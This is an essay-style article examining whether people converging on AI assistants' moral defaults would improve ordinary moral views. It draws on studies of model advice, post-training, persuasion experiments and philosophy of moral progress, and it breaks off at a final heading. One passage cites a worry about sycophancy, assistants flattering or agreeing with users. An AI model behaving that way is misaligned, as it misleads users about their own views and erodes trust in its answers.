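# Whether Convergence on AI Moral Defaults Would Improve the Average Person's Moral Views

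## What AI moral defaults are and what convergence on them means

A moral default is the moral judgment or leaning an AI assistant shows when the user has not asked for a particular viewpoint. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. Many people now ask these assistants how to treat a partner, a parent or a colleague, and a handful of models answer nearly all of them. If the answers lean one way, people who take them seriously may come to lean the same way. Whether that would improve ordinary moral opinion depends partly on facts about the models and their users, and partly on what counts as an improvement.

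Van Nuenen's *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) includes one such request, posted to r/relationship_advice, a Reddit forum where strangers advise one another and vote on the advice. A man asked whether he should break up with his girlfriend of three years. He had saved for eight years while living with his parents. She rented and earned less, and although he loved her, he resented that the cost of a house would fall on him. The reply with the most votes told him to break up with her, for her sake: "she deserves someone better. You sound selfish". A language model's reply began by thanking him for his openness, sorted his worries under headings such as "Reflect on Your Priorities", described his anxiety as understandable rather than calling him selfish, and ended by offering to help him plan a conversation with her.

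The model's reply contains no verdict, but it isn't entirely neutral. It treats his resentment as a feeling to work through, while the forum treated it as a fault. Much of an assistant's moral default consists of what it emphasizes in this way and how willing it is to judge at all.

That willingness varies by model. Ayad and Mitra (2026), in *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, put 690 simulated questions to four models, mostly about small quarrels that end in "was I wrong?" In one example, Jason wore a dirty T-shirt to his nephew's birthday party and his sister-in-law called it disrespectful. No model refused to engage. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit verdict in about 65% of its replies, while OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini and two of Meta's Llama models more often offered perspectives without a verdict.

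A model's default also differs from what it can write. In a side test on 500 posts, van Nuenen told four models to answer as a commenter on the forum would. The gap between the models' and the forum's rates of recommending a break-up shrank by 38%, and the model from the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote "DUMP HER". GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, still hedged. So for at least some models, one instruction could make the replies less soft. All four were cheap models, and newer ones have since overtaken them. Reddit's voters also reward bluntness, which makes the forum harsher than most friends would be. Van Nuenen chose it for that reason and does not present it as a source of good advice.

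### How a default arises

A language model is first trained to predict the next word across a vast body of writing, and it picks up the moral opinions in that writing, including the prejudiced ones. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) name this as one source of the values in models' advice, and the preferences of the people who train the models as another.

After this stage, a model will continue almost any text in almost any voice. Post-training uses human ratings and written principles to shape how the model answers, which gives it a recognisable manner. Post-training usually has two parts. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate good answers to many questions. In preference optimization, people compare pairs of answers to the same question, and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer.

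Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Drifts* that human ratings were not the main source of moral defaults in small open models. They assembled 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", and collected five answers to each at many points during post-training. Another model then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Averaging those probabilities over a topic in effect measures the tested model's default on it.

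Fine-tuning set the default early on. When the researchers trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, almost entirely within the first 9% of training. When they trained the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, neutrality barely changed and support for immigration rose by 0.15. They think the likely reason is that the WildChat answers came from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that tended to give neutral, refusal-like replies. If so, training data can pass a default from one company's model to another's without anyone deciding that it should.

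Preference optimization then changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers in the standard datasets expressed nearly the same values. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs of answers that did differ in values, this stage changed the models' values too. Human ratings can therefore shape a moral default, but only when raters choose between answers that differ morally. The large companies do not publish their full training methods, so the relative influence of each stage may be different in the leading assistants.

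Some companies also write principles down. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and values the company wants its assistant Claude to have. Anthropic uses it at several stages of training, partly by having Claude generate practice material from it. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives an example in which Claude writes two replies to an invented question about a relationship, and a separate copy of Claude grades them against the constitution.

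The finished default therefore combines what people have written, the example answers developers picked, raters' preferences and the company's guidelines. Nobody derived it from a moral theory, and nobody checked it against an agreed list of correct moral answers, because none exists. That does not make the default bad, and most people's moral views developed at least as accidentally.

### How many people ask

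In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% had asked AI for advice (Gault, November 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). The habit looks less common among adults. In a poll of 2,000 British adults released in October 2026 by the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, 21% of all respondents and 42% of Generation Z adults used chatbots for personal guidance. According to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*, 54% of those who used AI this way found it more helpful than their family and friends.

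These figures cover advice in general, and explicitly moral questions seem to be a small part of it. In a sample of about 639,000 Claude conversations from March and April 2026, Anthropic classed roughly 6% as requests for personal guidance and sorted those into nine subjects. Health, careers, relationships and money made up 76% of these requests, and ethics was one of the five subjects that made up the rest.

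This does not show that assistants have little moral influence, because most of their moral guidance probably comes in answers to questions that people don't think of as ethical. The man with the house savings, for example, would count under relationships, but whether he was being selfish is a moral question.

### Convergence, and the average person's view

Convergence means that many people's moral views move toward the same default and so become more alike. *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that a model built to promote one moral aim, such as long-term well-being, carries a moral commitment, and that millions of users may "inherit this same commitment without ever making it".

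This assumes there is one default to converge on, and the evidence for that is mixed. Chen and colleagues took 5,728 real dilemmas from four advice forums on Reddit, each with two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. They labelled the main value behind each option and had three models from different companies choose. In every forum, all three models favoured exploration and personal growth over benevolence and connection. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5% of the choices unchanged, so the order does not explain the preference. However, the models had to choose without explanation, whereas an assistant in a real conversation can soften or qualify its choice.

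Models also seem to draw on a narrow range of considerations. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares people and models on 1,618 dilemmas from an online forum. The ten most frequent values make up 81.6% of all the values in the models' responses, against 35.2% for people. The models' verdicts closely matched people's where people largely agreed.

The models can disagree on individual cases. Van Nuenen had four models sort 11,565 relationship posts into 70 categories, and all four agreed on only 17.8% of them. One post came from a 19-year-old whose boyfriend insisted on weekends with his family although large groups made her severely anxious. One model classed it as a violation of her boundaries, and the other three gave it neutral labels such as family conflict. Overall, the assistants share a general outlook but differ on many particular judgments. People who consult them may therefore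 converge on the outlook sooner than on particular judgments.

The average person's view means the mean or median judgment in a population. It does not describe the best or worst judgments, which matters a great deal once people's views start to change.

### Moving, moving somewhere better, and moving for good reasons

Experiments are needed to tell whether AI changes people's views because, as Anthropic concedes, a transcript does not show whether Claude changed anyone's mind. Small studies suggest that AI can. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people's moral ratings shifted after short chatbot conversations. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), an AI that explained its answers swayed 165 people about as much as a human majority did. In both studies, the researchers had set up the AI to push people in a chosen direction, which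 is different from an assistant responding with its ordinary defaults.

Whether moving toward an AI default improves people's moral views depends on the content of that default, and judging the content requires some standard of better and worse. People could move a long way toward a bad default or ignore an excellent one.

Someone may arrive at a sounder view of how to treat her father without being able to give a reason for it. In an interview for Nautilus' *Can AI Help Us Be Better People?* (2023), the philosopher Jon Rueda described an assistant designed to address this concern. It would copy Socrates' method, exposing weak points in the user's argument and never telling the user what is right. Such an assistant might improve people's reasoning without drawing them toward any verdict of its own. Rueda also feared that people who defer to AI on ethical decisions could lose moral skills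 over time.

A calculation shows why the first two matters are distinct. Suppose three people rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly a grown child is obliged to look after an ailing parent. Their ratings are 20, 50 and 80. The assistant's default is 65, and each person moves 40% of the way toward it, so a rating of *v* becomes *v* + 0.4 × (65 − *v*). The new ratings are 38, 56 and 74. The mean rises from 50 to 56, and the range, the distance between the lowest and highest ratings, shrinks from 60 to 36.

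Nothing so far tells whether this is an improvement. If the best answer is 80, the three people's errors were 60, 30 and 0, an average of 30. Afterwards the errors are 42, 24 and 6, an average of 24. The group has gained, but the person who was right is now wrong by 6, and nobody is left who holds the correct view. Convergence can raise the average and lower the best. The same movement has quite different effects if the best answer lies elsewhere:

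| Best answer | Average error of the three people | Error of the mean view | Error of the person who began at the best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30, then 24 | 30, then 24 | 0, then 6 |
| 50 | 20, then 14 | 0, then 6 | 0, then 6 |
| 20 | 30, then 36 | 30, then 36 | 0, then 18 |

The range shrinks from 60 to 36 in every row, so a fall in disagreement is not evidence of improvement. In the middle row, the mean view starts exactly right and ends wrong by 6, yet the three people are on average closer to the truth than before. So "the average person's view improves" and "people's views improve on average" are different claims, and either can be true without the other.

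If the default is closer to the best answer than people are on average, the average error must fall. A somewhat worse default can also help when people have erred in opposite directions. When the best answer is 30, the default is off by 35 and people by about 27 on average, yet their average error still falls to 26. If the three keep consulting the assistant and move 40% of the remaining distance each time, they all end up near 65. With a best answer of 80, their average error then falls toward 15 but no further, and the person who began with no error ends up off by about 15 as well.

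The example is crude because people do not all move by the same fraction, and because the calculation depends on a moral question having a best answer, which many philosophers deny. But it is enough to show what the disagreement is about.

Supporters of convergence argue that the defaults are less prejudiced and better reasoned than the average person's judgments, so most people would gain by moving toward them. Critics who follow the philosopher John Stuart Mill reply that convergence would turn even true beliefs into what he called dead dogma, which people hold without knowing the reasons for or against them. Others object to moral deference, which is holding a moral belief because a source said so, and argue that people should see for themselves why an act is wrong. Still others distrust the defaults themselves, arguing that companies choose them to avoid complaints and lawsuits and have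 no particular reason to choose the right ones.

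## What could count as an improvement in someone's moral views

Nobody can measure how far a person's moral view is from the best answer without already knowing that answer, and there is nowhere to look it up. People who say that moral views have improved therefore rely on some other sign of improvement, and philosophers disagree about which sign to trust.

Suppose a manager at a small firm has always passed over job applications from people with foreign names. He thought this was fine because he assumed these applicants would need more help settling in, but he comes to think it is wrong. Suppose a woman has for years given her spare money to a brother who struggles with his rent, because she believed family comes before strangers. She comes to believe she ought to help whoever needs it most, even if her brother then gets nothing.

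### Whether improvement requires moral facts

The word "improvement" suggests getting closer to something, most obviously the truth, so it seems to presuppose moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels. *Moral Realism* (Sayre-McCord 2026) compares the claim that Nigel ought to keep his promise with the claim that Nyx is a black cat. Realists take both as reports of fact and hold that some moral reports are correct. If they are right, the manager has improved in the same way as someone who stops believing that the sun goes round the earth.

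Some realists also treat moral improvement as evidence that there are moral facts. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, the philosopher Michael Huemer observes that values have become more liberal over human history, and he argues that the best explanation is that liberalism is objectively correct. According to Sauer's (2023) description of Huemer's mechanism in *Moral Teleology*, people who are a little less biased than their contemporaries tend to become leaders, scholars and preachers, and their influence slowly reduces bias in their societies.

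Sauer believes in moral progress but not in moral realism. He doubts that reasoning explains why the liberal shift came only in the last three centuries, because people could reason long before then and influential people had long argued against bias. He prefers a cultural explanation, in which the medieval church's marriage rules broke up tight kin groups and people without such groups learned to cooperate with strangers. If he is right, we can explain the shift without moral facts. But there could still be moral facts, and calling the shift an improvement might still require them.

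Kitcher (2012), in his *Précis of The Ethical Project*, argues that someone's moral views could improve without that person observing a moral phenomenon others had missed. His main example is John Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker whose employer asked him to draw up a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman. Woolman did so, but felt "afflicted in his mind". He became confident that slavery was wrong only after long discussion with other Quakers and with people who defended slavery. Röntgen discovered X-rays because he saw a screen glow, but Kitcher finds no comparable moral phenomenon that Woolman noticed and that escaped the thousands of others who did such things every day.

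Kitcher concludes that we should explain moral progress first and then define moral truth in terms of it. On his view, ethics can improve by overcoming problems, without moving toward an ideal, just as transport improves when journeys become quicker or safer even though there is no ideal transport system. He counts a moral claim as true if people adopted the rule behind it in a step forward and would keep that rule through every later step forward.

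A realist could answer that Woolman may have discovered a truth even if nobody can say how. Rottschaefer (2012) accepts Kitcher's history of ethical progress and still thinks that a modest realism helps to explain it. But realism is less useful in practice than it sounds. *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (Buchanan and Powell 2018) argues that earlier generations made so many moral errors that even a realist has little reason to think people today know all the moral facts. A realist therefore needs evidence that the manager's new view is closer to the truth, and will probably look for the same evidence as a non-realist, such as whether the view fits the manager's other beliefs or whether he was well informed when he changed his mind. The realist treats these as signs of improvement, while many non-realists think that improvement consists in them.

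### Standards that begin with what people already value

The political philosopher John Rawls described a method he called reflective equilibrium, in which a person compares her judgments about particular cases with her general principles and adjusts whichever seems less secure until they fit. On this standard, a new view is an improvement if it fits better with the rest of what she believes after she has thought it through.

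The manager probably believes that a job should go to whoever will do it best. He would also be indignant if a firm abroad threw out his own application because of his surname. His old practice is hard to reconcile with either view, and he loses less by giving up the practice than he would by giving up the views. So he has improved by his own standards.

The philosopher Sharon Street goes further and argues that this kind of fit makes a claim about reasons true. Street (2010), in *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?*, presents constructivism as a theory of what moral truth is, in competition with realism. Under her definition, which Guardo quotes in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, something is a reason for a person if the judgment that it is one survives scrutiny from the person's other judgments about reasons. Guardo notes that this makes reasons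 depend on what the person in fact values. In an illustration from Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), a woman has devoted herself to an eccentric project for which she needs a calculator. Buying one is good from her standpoint, even if everyone else thinks she is wasting her talents.

A manager who valued national purity above everything, and who would willingly accept being rejected abroad because his own name was foreign there, might have no inconsistency to correct. Such people are probably rare, but a standard based on consistency gives no reason to say they would improve by changing their minds.

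Whether the sister's new view is an improvement depends on details about her. If she helped her brother out of habit while believing all along that everyone's suffering matters equally, her new view removes a conflict between what she did and what she believed. But if she promised her parents to look after him, and being a good sister is among the things she cares about most, the new view is a mistake by her own standards, perhaps one she made because she couldn't answer a clever argument on the spot.

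Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard begin from a different theory, expressivism, which holds that moral claims mainly express commitments rather than describe facts. For Gibbard, calling an act wrong is, roughly, accepting norms under which guilt and anger about it make sense. On this view, a person who says her views have improved is judging from the commitments she has now, because she cannot step outside all of her commitments to judge them. The usual comparison is the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors who rebuild their ship at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others.

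Blackburn denies that this means anything goes. On his view, someone who says that slavery would be wrong even if everybody approved of it expresses a commitment that does not change with people's approval. Gibbard is also willing to speak of progress. In his review of *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, he calls general progress over recent centuries "vast", though he means progress of every kind, not only moral progress.

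Street judges a change in moral views by the commitments of the person whose mind changed, whereas expressivists appeal to the commitments of whoever is judging the change. An expressivist who values equal treatment can therefore say that the manager has improved even if his old views were perfectly consistent. Hardly anyone would disagree, at least in public. Buchanan and Powell cite research that found near-universal endorsement of racial equality in the United States. People will disagree more about the sister. Someone devoted to impartial benevolence will admire her, while someone who thinks family duties are central to a decent life will see a moral loss. Each can give reasons, but neither can settle the matter without relying on their own commitments. Likewise, a company or researcher who reports that an assistant has improved its users' views is relying on moral commitments and should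 be ready to defend them.

### Standards that begin with what morality is for, and whom it covers

Kitcher sees ethics as a social technology for remedying what he calls altruism failures, in which one member of a group fails to adjust to what another clearly wants. Early humans could respond to one another's wishes well enough to live in small bands, but not reliably enough to live there peacefully. The first rules, probably to share food and not to start fights, were remedies for these failures. On his view, ethics improves when it remedies them better. He wants people to do this for the whole species, as their ancestors did for the band.

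On this account, the manager committed an altruism failure whenever he ignored an applicant's plain wish for a hearing, and he no longer thinks this acceptable. Buchanan, in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, objects that Kitcher equivocates about the original function of ethics. If altruism failures are bad because they cause conflict, the manager hardly failed by ignoring a few applicants who had no power to make trouble. Buchanan and Powell press this objection against what they take to be Kitcher's view, that progress must benefit everyone involved. They point out that exploited groups often cannot make life unpleasant for their exploiters. If ignoring people's wishes is bad in itself, the difficulty disappears. Kitcher's account of Woolman fits this reading better, because he describes the advance as people recognising that they had neglected the desires of slaves, and does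 not make it depend on any threat the slaves posed.

The theory is harder to apply to the sister, because she commits an altruism failure either way. She used to neglect the strangers' wishes, and now she neglects her brother's. Kitcher's ideal is that everyone has a serious and equal chance of a worthwhile life, which favours the strangers if they are worse off. But he also thinks that lasting relationships are a large part of what makes a life worthwhile, and gives loving families as an example of people who actually work through moral problems together.

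Kitcher considers two simple rules for judging changes in ethics that serve one purpose at the expense of another. One counts a change as progress only if nothing is lost, and the other counts it as progress if anything is gained. He rejects both and leaves people to weigh the gains and losses in discussion. He also allows that some conflicts may have no resolution, so rival traditions could go on improving forever without agreeing.

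Buchanan and Powell start from changes that almost everyone they address would call progress, such as the abolition of slavery, the growth of women's rights and the decline of racial discrimination. They sort these into ten types and focus on one, the extension of moral concern to those who had been arbitrarily excluded from it. Many people now think that treating someone differently requires a morally relevant difference, and that race or ethnicity alone isn't one. A foreign name on a job application isn't one either, so the manager's change is close to a textbook case of this type of progress.

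Buchanan and Powell's standard does not show that the sister has improved, though her change can look like a further step from caring about one's family to caring about everyone. They warn that more inclusive commitments could weaken people's commitments to their own group too much, and they doubt that a society of completely impartial people, who loved everyone equally, would suit beings like us. They also point out that liberals who agree on the equal worth of all people still disagree about what it requires. The sister may always have believed that a stranger's life is worth as much as her brother's. In that case she never excluded strangers from moral concern. She gave her brother priority, and being someone's brother may well be a relevant difference.

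Sauer complains that their list of types leaves out gains in well-being. Adding them would help with the sister's case. He reports that, across countries, people rate their lives about one point higher on a ten-point scale when average income is four times as high. If something similar holds between individuals, the same sum does much more for a very poor stranger than for a brother who is short of rent. But she would learn only how much good the money would do for each of them, and would still have to decide whether her brother has a different kind of claim on her.

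### Standards for how a view changes

A procedural standard is a test of how a change of view came about, not of the view that resulted. The philosopher Roderick Firth described an extreme model of good moral judgment, an ideal observer who knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine everyone's experience, has no personal stake or attachment, and is consistent. Nobody is like this, but people can move closer to it or further away.

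In a deliberative poll, a method designed by the political scientist James Fishkin, the organisers survey a random sample of the public and give them balanced briefing papers. The participants discuss the issue in small groups with a moderator, question experts who disagree with one another, and then answer the survey again. The second set of answers is meant to approximate what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider the issue properly. Researchers have since compared conversations with an AI to deliberative polls.

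Buchanan and Powell list similar conditions. They think people can better trust their moral judgments when they have good factual information, open discussion that leaves out no point of view, knowledge of how moral norms have changed before, and some protection against predictable biases. Large inequalities between people are one source of bias. Tocqueville quotes a French aristocrat's affectionate letter to her daughter, which mentions in passing that the authorities had broken a tax protester on the wheel and hanged thirteen others. The victims came from the village next to her family's estate, and she calls their punishment a fine example.

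The manager's old view met these conditions poorly. He believed that applicants with foreign names would need extra help, but he never interviewed any, so he couldn't find out whether he was right. Buchanan and Powell describe the same pattern in whole societies, where discrimination keeps people from showing what they can do and so seems to confirm the prejudice behind it. Better information and a few conversations with the people he rejected would probably have changed his mind. But if he changed his view only because his colleagues changed theirs, he has not improved by a procedural standard, even if his new view is right.

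Information would matter to the sister too, since she may have had no idea how much good her money could do elsewhere, but it would not settle whether her brother's claim has extra weight. Firth's observer does not settle this either, even though it has no attachments and so no brother. It can judge impartially and still approve of people who put their families first, just as a childless judge can think that parents should attend to their own children before other people's.

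A well-run deliberative poll might easily leave participants divided. After careful discussion, one participant could move from favoring family loyalty to favoring impartial help while another moved the opposite way. Both would have improved by a procedural standard, which judges how people reach their views, but they would disagree as much as before.

### Whether the standards are liberal from the start

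The standards largely agree about the manager, but their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems. Someone who believes that people owe most to their own kin, faith or nation can object that impartiality, inclusion and open debate are liberal values, so tests that use them will favour liberal conclusions.

Some accounts of moral progress are not neutral. Buchanan and Powell say that they choose examples of inclusion that are uncontroversial from a broadly liberal point of view. Tiribelli writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Moral Progress* (2024) that Buchanan and Powell's theory implies that large-scale moral progress by peaceful means is likely only in a broadly liberal and at least minimally democratic order. Kitcher's rules for an ideal conversation are even less neutral, because he counts belief in a God who issues commands as a factual mistake that spoils the discussion. Under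 his rules, a sister who supported her brother because scripture told her to could not offer that as a reason.

One of Sauer's two replies is that every field judges its past by its present standards, and nobody thinks this discredits modern science or mathematics. This reply is not very convincing, because a scientific theory also has to predict what happens, and it is unclear what the equivalent requirement would be in ethics.

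Sauer's other reply is better. If a society of chess players woke up one morning as poker players, they would have no reason to call poker superior just because they now play it. Sauer argues that moral change is usually different. It is more like some of the chess players finding that the rules work badly for them and asking for a few changes, which suit more people and which others then copy. Each stage arises because people find the previous one unsatisfactory by its own standards. Modern biology likewise developed within a religious culture that could not sustain its own account of nature.

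The same reasoning can apply to a particular person. If people think that members of their own group matter because they can suffer, or reason, or run their own lives, they will find that outsiders can too. Sauer locates the inconsistency there, and someone with no liberal beliefs can recognize it. If the manager believes that reliable, hard-working people deserve a job, and then learns that applicants with foreign names are reliable and hard-working about as often as others, his old practice fails by his own criterion. This seems the best answer to the charge of circularity, because its premises come from the person whose view is in question.

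Sauer grants that caring only about one's own group involves no logical contradiction, so the argument will not persuade someone who thinks descent itself is what counts. The story of the chess players also assumes that people changed the rules because they had learned something. If they changed them under pressure, or because everyone had begun listening to the same adviser, the reply is no longer convincing.

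The case against prejudice also does little to support the sister's new view, because being her brother is not a quality that strangers turn out to share. Anyone who thinks her new view is better has to argue for impartial help directly. This matters because AI defaults cover both sorts of question. An assistant that talked the manager out of his old practice would have improved his view by nearly any standard. Chen and colleagues found a preference for personal growth over connection, which is more like the sister's change. Adopting that preference might make a user's view better or worse, depending on which standard one accepts.

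### Verdict, grounds and conduct

The manager might conclude that passing over people with foreign names is wrong because he has seen that the practice is arbitrary, or because an assistant told him so. Or he might still think the practice is fine but give it up because a lawyer warned him. These outcomes differ in his verdict (the judgment he reaches), his grounds (his reasons for it) and his conduct.

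Philosophers of moral progress disagree about how much the reasons behind a change matter. Tiribelli distinguishes a broad conception, on which any morally desirable change is progress, from a narrow one, on which progress has to come from people using or improving their moral capacities. Buchanan and Powell give the example of the emperor Caracalla, who extended Roman citizenship to nearly all free men in the empire in 212. Some historians suspect that he wanted more taxes and soldiers. If so, the change was good for the new citizens, but Buchanan and Powell would not call it moral progress in the full sense. They make a similar point about murder rates in Europe, which have fallen about fiftyfold since 1450. If people at first killed less often only because the state punished killing and trade made peace profitable, their morals had not improved, though many people have since come to believe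 sincerely that killing strangers is wrong.

Tiribelli applies the narrow view to AI. She asks whether AI leads people to use their moral capacities more or less, not whether it happens to reduce some harm. She worries mostly about systems that sort people into like-minded groups and so shield them from unfamiliar reasons. Such sorting is nearly the opposite of convergence on one default, but her test applies to both. The test also resembles Mill's demand that people know the grounds of what they believe.

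Buchanan and Powell suspect that better moral concepts and reasoning count as moral progress only if they lead to better behaviour, motives or character. By that standard, a manager who can explain well why discrimination is wrong but still prefers applicants with familiar names has improved little.

People can endorse the right moral view and still be prejudiced or act against it. The research on American attitudes that Buchanan and Powell cite found that implicit prejudice remained pervasive even though nearly everyone endorsed racial equality. Woolman wrote a bill of sale for an enslaved woman while his conscience troubled him. People's conduct can also improve while their views stay the same. Sauer recommends removing from applications the personal details that trigger bias. A firm that did this would treat foreign applicants better, whatever its manager believed.

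Much of the evidence about AI and moral opinion concerns verdicts, because they are the easiest of the three to measure. The chatbot experiment with 53 people, for instance, recorded moral ratings, which do not show whether a person could defend her new view or would act on it.

Judging grounds separately from verdicts also helps when the standards conflict. People who disagree about whether the sister's new verdict is better may still agree that her grounds are better. She used to support her brother because that was what people did, and she has now thought about what she owes him and what she owes strangers. If she thinks further and decides that he should come first after all, she will return to her original verdict but understand it better than before.

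## The case that convergence would improve most people's views

Few people arrive at their moral views by careful study. They pick them up from parents, friends, churches, newspapers and, lately, social media. The case for convergence starts from this fact, because it only has to show that an assistant's default is better than what people would otherwise have. It does not have to show that the default is right. In its strongest form it runs as follows:

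1. An assistant's default draws on more information than the median person has.
2. The assistant is not a party to the user's dispute, so self-interest distorts its judgment less.
3. Developers train open bigotry out of their assistants.
4. People take up at least some of the advice.
5. Without an assistant, most people would rely on feeds, peers and inherited prejudice, not on careful private reflection.

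So as people drift toward the defaults, the average view improves, and the people who start furthest away improve most.

The claim about who improves most follows arithmetically from people moving part of the way to the default. In the earlier example about caring for an ailing parent, where everyone moved 40% of the way, the person who began furthest from the best answer gained the most, and the person who had been right lost a little. A supporter of convergence can accept that loss because the gain elsewhere is larger.

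The argument combines the work of two groups that have had little contact. Writers on media and politics have argued since early 2026 that chatbots move people's opinions closer to each other and to those of experts. Moral philosophers have argued for about a decade that a machine could help people make better moral decisions.

### Assistants as a converging medium

Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, calls a communication technology diverging if its spread moves people's senses of reality further apart, and converging if it brings them closer together. The printing press was diverging in sixteenth-century Europe, as social media is now. His best example of convergence is American network television. In the mid-1960s, nine in ten sets in use at dinner time were showing one of three newscasts, and with only three competitors, none gained much by being different.

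Matthews likens chatbots to network television. A social media algorithm picks different material for each user, but a language model behaves basically the same for everyone until somebody gives it context. His main example is Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers on the social network X. After an American immigration officer shot and killed Renee Good in her car, Musk claimed that she had tried to run people over. When users asked Grok, it answered that she had not. Matthews reports that the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave similar answers.

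The philosopher Dan Williams expects language models to move people toward expert opinion. His essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026), argues that social media shifted power from experts to the masses, while language models "are a technocratising force". He explains this partly by commercial incentives. Companies hope to grow rich by selling expert-level help, and partisan or false output is bad for that business. Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026) gives the example that law firms will not pay for inaccurate summaries of case law, however entertaining. Chatbots are also patient and polite, and the conversation is private, so users can admit a mistake without losing face.

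Williams compares this to a proposal the journalist Walter Lippmann made about a century ago. According to Hvylya's *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus*, Lippmann wanted expert bodies to assemble the facts that citizens could not gather themselves, and Williams thinks chatbot companies are now accidentally building something similar.

In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times used tens of thousands of survey answers about policy and society to test how the main chatbots steer political conversations. All of them nudged people away from the most extreme positions, even when the chatbot knew the user's politics. OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek pushed toward the centre-left, and Grok pushed toward the centre-right. UnHerd (2026) calls the analysis questionable. Because the data were survey answers,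 they are better evidence of which way the chatbots push than of how far anyone moved. Where Grok and GPT push most people in opposite directions, they cannot both be bringing them closer to informed opinion.

The economics blogger Noah Smith reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason in an essay that Asia Times republished. He argues that people mostly talk politics with their own side, but an AI has learned from the writing of both sides, so someone who consults it gets views closer to the country's average.

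If that is where defaults come from, convergence would not improve the average view, because a default equal to the population's average leaves that average unchanged. With a default of 50, the three people who rated the duty to an ailing parent at 20, 50 and 80 would move to 32, 50 and 68. They would disagree less, but their mean would still be 50. The benign case therefore depends on Williams's version, in which the default is closer to informed opinion than the public is.

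These writers admit a good deal of doubt. Hvylya's *Philosopher explained how LLMs could undo the damage* reports that Williams calls his thesis "highly speculative" and says his own extensive use of language models persuaded him most. He also warns that expert opinion is sometimes wrong and that losing epistemic diversity, the variety of beliefs and ways of thinking in a society, could be dangerous. Matthews offers only a "provisional theory". He worries most about sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user, because it would let users' realities drift apart again. Smith concedes in a note that getting everyone to believe the same thing is different from getting them to believe the correct thing.

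Matthews's history of television includes a moral example of that difference. In 1961 the head of CBS, William Paley, fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, the activists who rode buses through the South to challenge segregation. A few years later Smith could say the same things without trouble, because the mood of the country and the networks had changed. The shared default on segregation in 1961 was therefore worse than Smith's own view.

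### From facts to values

Most of the evidence in these essays is about factual questions, such as whether a driver aimed her car at an officer or whether vaccines cause autism. Such questions have experts, and people can check whether the experts were right. It is much less clear who would be an expert on whether the woman in the previous section should keep supporting her brother. Extending the argument from facts to values is a further step that Matthews's and Williams's main arguments do not cover.

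It is reasonable to expect convergence to improve most people's views if many moral errors rest on mistakes that an assistant could correct without settling anyone's basic values. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* describes several such mistakes, including ignorance, confusion and favouritism. It notes that nearly everyone already accepts these as faults, since people cite them when they criticise others' moral judgments. Correcting them therefore holds people to standards they already have.

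Support for the death penalty can rest on a factual error. Thurgood Marshall, a justice of the US Supreme Court, argued in the 1970s that Americans were largely unaware of the facts that matter for judging capital punishment, and that they would find it unjust if they knew them. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* cites a 1976 study as confirming this. A man might support executions only because he believes they deter murderers better than life in prison does. An assistant can tell him what the research on deterrence has found, and if the research does not support his belief, he should change his mind by his own standards. The assistant can do this without taking a view on the value of a murderer's life. It can't help in this way someone who thinks that murderers deserve to die whatever the effect on crime.

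The same paper illustrates partiality with a transplant surgeon's story. The hospital woke him at three in the morning to tell him that a kidney donor had died in a car crash, and he had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would get the kidney. He was groggy, had no time to look at the charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others. Suppose he chose a patient he was fond of over one with a stronger claim based on medical need and time spent waiting. He would not defend fondness as a reason for his choice. A program with the charts and no favourites could have compared the two patients on grounds he accepts. But fondness is an error here because his role requires him to be impartial. A sister's role may not, and removing partiality from a judgment improves it only where partiality is inappropriate.

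Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) point out in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* that India and Zaire used military quarantines against bubonic plague in the 1990s. Governments did not enforce such quarantines against HIV, tuberculosis or malaria, which make far more people ill and kill far more. Most people think it wrong to confine others when there are other ways to prevent an outbreak. Someone who holds this principle and approved of the plague quarantines, but would be appalled to see tuberculosis patients treated the same way, has to find a relevant difference between the cases. The diseases may differ in how fast they spread, for instance. But if the only difference is that plague is unfamiliar and frightening, he has applied his principle inconsistently, and an AI assistant could show him this by comparing the cases. Consistency alone would not tell him whether to oppose the plague quarantines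 or accept more quarantines for other diseases.

In each example the assistant improves a view by supplying something the person already wanted, so a supporter of convergence need not claim that the assistant has better values. The sister's question may contain no such mistake. The improvement we can expect in the benign case depends on what share of ordinary moral disagreements are like the surgeon's rather than hers, which the media essays do not estimate.

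### Machines that give moral verdicts

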